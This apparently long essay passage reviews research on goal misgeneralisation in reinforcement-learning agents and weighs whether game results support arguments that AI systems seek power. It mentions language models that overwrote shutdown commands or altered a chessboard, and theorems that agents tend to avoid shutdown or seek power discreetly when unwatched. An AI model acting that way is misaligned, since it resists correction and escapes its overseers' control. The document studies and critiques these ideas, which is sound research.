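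Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran tests of this kind on single agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One agent learned a platform game called CoinRun, in which the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. To test whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right, they made the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

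The network that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent ran past that point. An agent's value estimates are therefore an unreliable guide to the cue that drives its actions.

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Unlike in an ordinary breakdown, the agent still acts competently in new conditions, but it pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues propose to measure this by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, either that it was heading for some goal or that it was following a fixed table that links whatever is in front of it to a move. They tried the method on paths they had generated themselves in a simple grid. A path that led efficiently to the wrong place had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that mostly wandered.

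### Collecting keys that open nothing

The clearest case of surplus collecting comes from Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games. A single agent moves through a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key, and collecting keys earns no reward. They trained the agent for 200 million steps in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

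With *k* keys and *c* chests, all within reach, an agent can open at most min(*k*, *c*) chests. In the training mazes every key could open a chest, so "pick up every key" was a good rule. In the test mazes half the keys were useless, but the agent routinely made detours to collect them all before opening the last chest.

Sometimes the agent also tried to reach the keys it already had. The game displays these in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent could spend the rest of an episode trying to get to them while a chest stayed shut. This is good evidence that the agent was responding to the sight of a key, since reaching a picture of a key it already has earns no reward.

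The spare keys are a hoard in the strict sense because the agents can never use them. The hoarding was emergent, since the designers neither rewarded key collecting nor demonstrated it. It did not involve denial, because the agents had no rival. Langosco and colleagues describe the habit from watching the agents and do not report how many surplus keys the agents collected.

Collecting spare keys reduces the agent's discounted reward only slightly. If seven spare keys take ten steps each, the agent opens the remaining chests 70 steps later. At the discount factor used here, 0.999, those chests keep 93% of their value. The agent loses much more only if the detours use up the time it needs to open the chests.

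Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested how often an agent must encounter spare keys in training before it stops over-collecting them. They rebuilt the game on a smaller grid, where some mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests and others were key-rich, with 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of key-rich mazes in training. As a rough measure of over-collecting, they recorded how many keys the agent carried, since any beyond three were useless in a key-rich maze.

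With standard training, the habit persisted unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were key-rich. An agent that met key-rich mazes 1% of the time still collected too many keys, even though roughly 4 million of its 400 million training steps were in those mazes.

The likely reason is that the habit barely lowered the agent's average score. Both kinds of maze allow at most three chests to be opened. If a share α of the mazes is key-rich and the habit loses a fraction *L* of the possible reward there, the average loss is about α*L*. With α at 1% and *L* at 30%, that is 0.3%, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of other imperfections. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that pursues the wrong aim everywhere can still count as well trained if the share of situations that reveal the wrong aim is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

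Their remedy is to train more often on the mazes where the agent does worst compared with the best possible score. They call this shortfall regret:

$$\text{regret} = \text{best possible return} - \text{return the agent achieves}$$

The researchers calculated the best possible return by checking 21,600 orders in which an agent could collect the keys and chests. With these exact values, their strongest method largely prevented over-collecting even when only one maze in 100,000 was key-rich. When the method instead estimated the best possible return from the agent's own highest score, it did worse than standard training. Agents seldom scored well in key-rich mazes by luck, so the estimate understated their shortfall there.

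The problem also ran the other way. Agents trained only on key-rich mazes did poorly when keys were scarce.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that kept preparing for a threat after it had gone. A single agent moves on a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the monster and the shield are both destroyed. The agent can carry up to ten shields, which give no reward themselves.

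The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. For each length they trained ten agents, dropped the best and the worst, and ran the other eight through 100 episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always around during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of a grid without them. In longer episodes, agents often destroyed every monster.

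Agents trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields and picked fewer apples than those trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, presumably because shields happened to be in their way. Shah and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving totals.

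The habit was partial, since the agents with the shortest training still picked apples and collected somewhat fewer shields than if they had always preferred shields. They may have learned a rule that depends partly on whether monsters are in view.

The extra shields may also have been reasonable given what the agents had learned. Monsters do not come back in this game, but an agent that has hardly ever seen an empty grid has had little chance to learn that. A person in its position might keep a few shields in case, but that wouldn't justify passing up apples to keep adding more. Recording how many shields the agents already held when they picked up another would help distinguish a small reserve from hoarding.

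Shah and colleagues count an agent as misgeneralising only if it can still do the intended task in the new conditions, but they do not require it to represent a goal internally. "The agent wants shields" and "the agent moves towards shields" can therefore describe the same policy, and neither description shows whether the agent plans.

### When training continues

In all these tests the policy was fixed, so the agents could not unlearn their habits. Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that never stopped learning. It earned a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped on a grid that could hold ten. The more trees it left, the faster new ones grew. By their formula, the chance of a new tree on any step was 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none.

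The agent first learned to chop quickly, and then usually cleared the whole grid. It kept following the rule "chop any tree" for a long time while earning almost nothing, but eventually learned to leave trees alone when few remained. An agent can learn little from a bare grid, which probably slowed the recovery. When the researchers set the chance of regrowth on a bare grid to zero, the trees never came back, so the agent could not benefit from a better rule.

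Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent on eight second goals, with 3 million steps per stage, and let every agent choose between pairs of objects. Agents still favoured colours and shapes from their first goal, even when the second goal had neither.

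A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how this can happen. Let *w* list the value an agent places on each colour and shape, and let φ be 1 for the features of the current goal and 0 for the rest. Training raises the goal's total value to some level *V* by changing only the values of the goal's own features:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{V - \phi\cdot w}{\phi\cdot\phi}\,\phi$$

If *V* is 4 and all values start at 0, training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. Training next on a black diamond gives black and diamond 2 each and doesn't change the values of red and cross. If the second goal is a red diamond instead, red already supplies 2 of the 4 needed, so red rises to 3 and diamond gets only 1. In Brown and Young's agents, too, a repeated feature grew stronger and limited how much value the new one gained. But the order of training seems to account for only a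 small part of the agents' preferences, because a version of the model that ignored order predicted them nearly as well.

The old goal was absent from the second stage of these experiments, so preferring it did not reduce the agent's reward. The study therefore shows that new training can leave an unused preference in place, but not that a preference survives when it lowers reward. By the same reasoning, an agent that had learned to tag and then trained alone in an orchard might start tagging again when a rival returned.

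It is also hard to predict which cue an agent will learn to follow. Brown and Young's agents generally went by shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went by colour in 89% of 102 trials. The results differed even though both groups used mazes and similar kinds of image-processing network.

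### Agents that trained with rivals

Researchers have done much less testing of this kind on agents that learned among rivals. Baker and colleagues trained their hide-and-seek agents further on five new single-agent tasks and compared them with untrained agents and with the novelty-seeking agents mentioned earlier.

| Task | What the agent had to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
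| Object counting | Watch six boxes go behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both other groups |
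| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the untrained agents, but slightly slower to reach it |

The shelter result is surprising, since hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. But on lock and return, agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first, which suggests that their memory had improved.

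We can't tell from these tasks whether hiders keep locking things after it stops earning reward. Two of the tasks reward locking. More importantly, the researchers replaced the last layer of each network with random numbers before the new training began. That layer turns the network's computations into actions, so replacing it would have broken any direct link between seeing a box and locking it.

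Baker and colleagues also tested the trained agents, without further training, in arenas with more hiders, ramps or boxes than in training. The agents had always trained with two ramps, but the hiders' reward fell only gradually with three or four. It would probably have fallen more sharply if they had learned a rule such as "lock two ramps, then build", because a seeker needs only one loose ramp to get over the wall. The hiders had evidently learned something that applied to additional ramps. Their reward also fell gradually with four to six hiders, and stayed nearly stable with extra boxes.

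But in all those arenas the seekers could still use a loose ramp, so locking it still helped the hiders. A better test would be to put the trained hiders in an arena with no seekers and count the ramps they lock. The arena would have to be open so that the hiders could see there were no seekers.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often agents that learned to tag under scarcity keep tagging when resources are plentiful. Leibo and colleagues came close when they paired such agents at different levels of apple supply to estimate the payoffs in Gathering, but those payoffs do not show how often the agents tagged each other. The farming agents of Hamon and colleagues don't answer the question either, because farming still benefited them when wild food returned.

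### Had the agents simply not met the new conditions?

A simpler explanation for the surplus keys and shields is that the agents had never learned what to do in the new conditions, so they were guessing and no learned rule had persisted. Two results support this explanation. Longer training episodes removed the habit in the monster experiment, and putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun.

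But unfamiliarity does not explain what the agents did instead, since an unprepared agent could also freeze or wander. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down. But when they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it moved as skilfully as before and followed that partner from one penalty to the next, scoring far worse than an agent acting at random. It could observe each penalty, so it had the information it needed to stop.

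Unfamiliarity less easily explains the behaviour in the key-rich mazes. Agents that encountered these mazes in 1% of training had plenty of experience with spare keys and still collected too many, because training penalised the habit too weakly to remove it. The tree-chopping agent eventually changed its rule after its reward collapsed. These rules therefore seem to last when dropping them would gain the agent little in training, and neither example shows a rule persisting despite steady, substantial losses.

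An experiment could separate habit from unfamiliarity by training tagging agents in both scarce and plentiful orchards, then switching from scarce to plentiful in the middle of an episode. Both conditions would be familiar, and only the switch would be new. If the agents stopped firing within a few steps of the apples appearing, they would be responding to current conditions. If they kept firing for hundreds of steps, the cause would have to be something carried over from the scarce period, perhaps in their memory.

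It is also unclear how often such habits arise when nobody sets out to produce them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the effect, and the key and shield experiments both changed the feature most likely to expose it. The agent that followed a misleading partner is better evidence, because another team had built it to study how agents learn from one another.

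## What the games show about power-seeking in AI

An agent that locks away a ramp or drives eleven rivals out of its part of an orchard has gained a little power. Some researchers worry that advanced AI systems will try to gain a great deal more. An argument that links the two runs as follows:

1. Control of resources helps an agent achieve many different goals.
2. Training strengthens whatever behaviour helps an agent earn reward.
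3. Agents in these games learned to control resources without anyone telling them to.
4. So agents too limited to reason about power may still seek it.

The usual argument for concern about power-seeking AI is about more sophisticated systems than these game-playing agents. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith expects power-seeking by default from systems that plan with strategic awareness and have problematic objectives. A hider that locks ramps may not plan this way, so the argument from games, if it works, extends the concern to much simpler agents.

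The conclusion that AI agents learn to seek power has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that some simple agent in some game will learn to take control of something, which the hiders have already done. The strong one is that training tends to produce agents that gain power wherever they operate, including power over people. Most of the disagreement is about how to get from the first reading to the second.

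### Does control help with many goals?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in 2012, as the thesis of instrumental convergence. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as resources and survival, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to keep running, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

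Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of this thesis. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. The player stands at a fork with a ghost on one side:

```
fork ── left ───> caught by the ghost
     └─ right ─┬─> apple
               └─> cherry
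```

Suppose we know only that the agent values one of these outcomes at 10, another at 5 and the remaining one at 0. There are six ways to assign the values:

| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is best in four of the six assignments because it keeps two outcomes within reach, while going left keeps only one. Nothing in the example makes the agent fear death. If going right led to 99 outcomes and going left still led to one, going right would be best in 99% of the assignments.

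Turner and colleagues extend this counting to games with many steps. If the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many goals. They define the power of a state *s* as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

where *R* is a randomly drawn reward function and *V\** is the best discounted return the agent could get under it. The formula leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can choose to settle in any of *n* states has a power of *n*/(*n*+1). The second option therefore adds 0.17 and the tenth adds less than 0.01, so an agent that already has plenty of options gains little,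 on average, from one more.

The theorem covers optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments, and it concerns an agent's own options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with a discount factor near 1 would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they note that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. The theorem therefore does not cover behaviour that restricts other agents, such as locking ramps and tagging rivals.

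The obvious objection to this premise is that gaining control has drawbacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that extra options cannot lower the best result an agent can achieve if the agent gives up nothing to get them and nothing else changes. But acquiring resources takes time and can provoke a response. In the worked example from Gathering, an impatient agent did better to keep picking apples than to stop and tag its rival. This objection limits the premise without refuting it, because control can help with many goals without always being worth pursuing.

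### Tarsney's limited defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how far instrumental convergence is true while assuming as little as possible about what agents want. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility and care about something, but that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one they favour. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

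If one position offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range of options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly prefer it and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Most real choices involve giving something up, which can make it impossible to rank positions by power. Suppose a game can end in four ways. One position lets the agent rule out any one ending and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one ending to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to three endings and 0 to the fourth can expect a utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that assigns 1 to only one ending and 0 to the rest can expect 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position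 is better depends on what the agent wants, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power avoids this problem.

A hider's goal is only to prevent one outcome: the seekers seeing its team. Locking tools away is a good way to prevent an outcome, but it would be much less useful to an agent that had to bring about one rare result. The hiders' behaviour may therefore result as much from their particular goal as from anything that goals have in common.

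Tarsney expects power to be most useful for predicting an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with complete control. He expects it to be much less useful when there are many rivals, because seeking power is then risky and closes off other options. The games roughly fit this. The hiders had the arena to themselves for 96 steps, and the lone tagger had the only beam. Both took control thoroughly. The Claude agent in the shared orchard had four armed neighbours and never secured a patch, though it also had far less practice.

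### Power among several agents

One person can have power without anyone else having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, but only because nobody insists on a different topping.

In a write-up of research that Turner supervised, Stavrianos examines the opposite case, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. He defines a player's power as the highest reward it could expect, given how the others are playing. Suppose two players each show a coin, and the first gets 1 point if the coins match while the second gets 1 if they don't. If both always show heads, the first wins every time, but the second could win every time by switching to tails. Each therefore has a power of 1, for a total of 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than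 1/2, and the total falls to 1.

Stavrianos proves that when the players' rewards add up to a fixed sum, their total power never falls below that sum and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium. As players improve, they stop making mistakes that others could exploit, so power becomes scarcer. Much the same happened in hide-and-seek, where the seekers could enter a shelter only while the hiders left ramps lying around.

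At the other extreme, all players receive the same reward. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* mentions a partial result that power is not scarce among such players. Most agents fall somewhere between. *Summary of the sequence* describes experiments that extended Turner's measure of power to several learning agents. Agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete unless the researchers tried to align those goals. If that holds more widely, conflict over resources can arise even when nobody sets agents against each other.

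### Does training produce whatever helps?

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could repeatedly reinforce a goal of acquiring resources, because many real tasks require them. Penalising power-seeking may not remove it, because power often helps a system earn reward. The penalty could instead teach the system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching.

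But training can strengthen only what an agent tries and is able to learn. Hide-and-seek agents trained on small batches never reached ramp defence, and agents with small networks seldom tagged in Gathering. More capable agents may discover more ways to take control, but they will also discover more strategies of other kinds. Larger networks increased tagging in Gathering, but they increased cooperation in Wolfpack, where joint hunting was the difficult skill that earned reward.

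The theorem is also limited to optimal agents, while training produces imperfect ones. Turner and Tadepalli partly address this by replacing optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger set. For example, a rule might take a number from 1 to 6 and send Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. The rule optimises nothing, yet five of its six settings keep him alive. A rule that sends him to the ghost whatever the setting is not retargetable, so their result doesn't apply to it.

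An agent's training can be compatible with many goals. In CoinRun, for example, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent learns one of the compatible goals at random and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on.

Any compatible goal that favours shutdown becomes one that favours carrying on if the value of the shutdown state is swapped with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent can then collect the higher value repeatedly. The new goal still fits the training, since neither state appeared in it. If there are *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least *n* counterparts that favour carrying on. With nine such states, at least 90% of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

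A state counts towards *n* only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than 1. An agent that arrives in a state on step 25 and stays there makes about 0.8 discounted visits when γ is 0.9 and 79 when γ is 0.99, so a high discount factor matters here, as it did for tagging.

The proof also assumes that an agent in the new situation cannot reach any state it met in training. Its assumption that the agent's goal is chosen at random from those that fit the training is harder to accept. Brown and Young's maze agents generally followed shape more than colour, although both fitted their training, so training evidently favours some of these goals over others. The favoured goals might lead to more or less power-seeking than randomly chosen ones.

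### Thorstad's objections

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that discussions of this subject often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments for existential risk depend on this last claim, and Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal argument nor the theorems establish it.

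Thorstad argues that money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several values may likewise refuse to sacrifice its other values for power. The games can't test this, because an agent rewarded only for collecting apples has no other value to weigh against tagging.

Thorstad disagrees with Turner and colleagues, arguing that shutdown avoidance would explain why a system already intent on disempowering people would be hard to stop, but not why a system would want to disempower them.

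He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent can settle in any of ten states in the ordinary world or any of 100 in Dreamland, where it counts sheep. If each state is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent will choose Dreamland under about 91% of goals. If the counting argument is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sensible agent would treat all 100 Dreamland states as much the same, we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either. This is a serious problem for predictions based on counting states, including Krakovna and Kramar's.

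Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose a kind person could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of their values would favour one of the three crimes, but it isn't luck that the person helps her. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by counting only goals that fit the agent's training, but they still treat those goals as equally likely.

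Thorstad is less convincing about goals that generalise badly. He notes that many examples, such as the agent that collected useless keys, involve very simple systems, and that GPT-4o could explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. But an agent can understand why a behaviour is wrong and still do it. The language models in Guo and colleagues' orchard stripped patches bare even after being told that a bare patch would never regrow.

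### Four objections to generalising from games

One objection is that opposed rewards make denial valuable by design. This objection is strong for hide-and-seek and for Dota 2, where the designers also rewarded denies directly. It is much weaker for Gathering, where the scarcity of apples alone made removing a rival worthwhile. The argument from games should therefore rest mainly on Gathering, even though the use of ramps in hide-and-seek is more famous.

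The designers also supplied the locks and beams. Hiders without a usable lock withheld a ramp by dragging it indoors instead, so agents can improvise to some extent. But the available tools strongly affect what agents learn. Hamon and colleagues' agents, which could improve food but not own it, learned to farm. The games show what agents do when taking control is easy, but not how often it will be easy in other settings.

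Selective reporting is harder to assess. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming by AI with the search for language in apes, a field that critics faulted for relying on striking anecdotes. Its examples of how researchers measure power-seeking include language models that "occasionally" altered a chessboard in their favour and "sometimes" overwrote a command to shut down. Readers can infer little about a general tendency from those words without the number of attempts and a comparison with models under no such pressure.

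The same selection problem affects games. Suppose researchers build 200 games in which denial is possible, and agents learn it in ten. If eight of those ten games are published but only 19 of the other 190 are, readers will find denial in 8 of 27 published games, or about 30%, even though agents learned it in only 5% of all the games. These numbers are invented, but some researchers do select for surprising results. Dharna and colleagues deliberately collected surprising behaviour, and Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show goals generalising badly.

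Selective reporting distorts estimates of how common denial is, but it can't explain differences between settings within a single study. Leibo and colleagues varied the apple supply and how long agents were removed from the game, and they reported the whole range of results, including settings where agents left each other alone. Papers sometimes report uneventful results too. In the AI Economist, for example, the agents that built houses never learned to block each other. Choosing a large set of games in advance and reporting every one would give a fairer estimate of how common denial is.

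Agents did not learn to tag when apples were very abundant, and hiders ignored food spread over too large an area to wall off. This is good evidence against a drive to control things for the sake of control. It fits instrumental convergence well, though, because an agent that wants control only as a means should stop seeking it when it no longer helps. But researchers mostly observed these agents under the conditions in which they had learned. An agent that learns to deny others resources when they are scarce might keep doing so when they are plentiful, just as the key collectors kept gathering keys in mazes with too few chests.

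### Local control and a general tendency

The lone tagger had local control of one part of one map, using a weapon it had practised with for thousands of episodes. A general tendency to gain power would also appear in unfamiliar settings, with new tools, and in pursuit of different goals. The experiments give good evidence of local control but almost none of a general tendency. In Thorstad's terms, they show that control can help in particular games and that some agents trained in those games pursue it. They don't show that a wide range of agents would, and they have no bearing on catastrophe.

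Agents can take control without reasoning about power, but this is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent that can't reason about power has no obvious way to recognise it in a new form. A hider with the rule "lock every ramp" would do nothing about a ladder. Simple training still doesn't guarantee safety, since the rule might cause harm wherever ramps are common, and a network trained without planning may learn to plan.

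Systems trained on a broad range of tasks could generalise further. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites InstructGPT, a language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French. The paper treats broad training as a reason for concern, since a misaligned goal could spread in the same way. Thorstad concludes instead that broad training corrects mistaken goals.

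The experiments with keys suggest that both can be right, since standard training stopped agents from collecting more keys than they needed only when enough of the mazes contained surplus keys. Broad training should weaken a tendency to take control if it includes enough situations where taking control doesn't help. If taking control helps in nearly all of them, broader training would probably strengthen the tendency.

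Carlsmith also raises the possibility that training systems not to seek power in unintended ways may not be very hard if designers try. In hide-and-seek, Gathering and the commons game, the designers didn't try to stop agents from learning denial, so we can't tell from its appearance how easily training could have removed it.

### Results that would count against each side

To test whether control helps with many goals, researchers could train 100 pairs of agents in the same arena with varied, unrelated goals, such as stacking boxes or reaching a particular corner. Replays with and without each lock would show whether the agents were denying each other tools. If agents withheld tools only when their goals conflicted directly, the claim that control helps with many goals would look much weaker. If most agents learned to withhold tools even when their goals didn't conflict, sceptics could no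 longer attribute the behaviour to opposed rewards.

To test for a general tendency to seek control, researchers could train one group of agents on many games in which control is rewarded and another on similar games in which it isn't. Both groups would then enter a new game with an unfamiliar way to exclude a rival, such as a gate instead of a lock. If the two groups used the gate equally often, the first group would have learned tricks specific to its training games, which would count against the strong reading of the argument. If the first group seized the gate much sooner, and kept doing so when sharing brought more reward, that would count against the view that such behaviour stays tied to the game in which it was learned.

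Penalising denial in some of the training games would test Carlsmith's possibility. Training the behaviour away would look fairly easy if the agents also stopped denying resources in games without a penalty, and hard if they found forms of denial that the penalty didn't cover. To address Thorstad's point about competing values, at least some agents should also earn reward for something that denial damages, such as the rival's harvest, so that taking control means giving up something they have learned to pursue.
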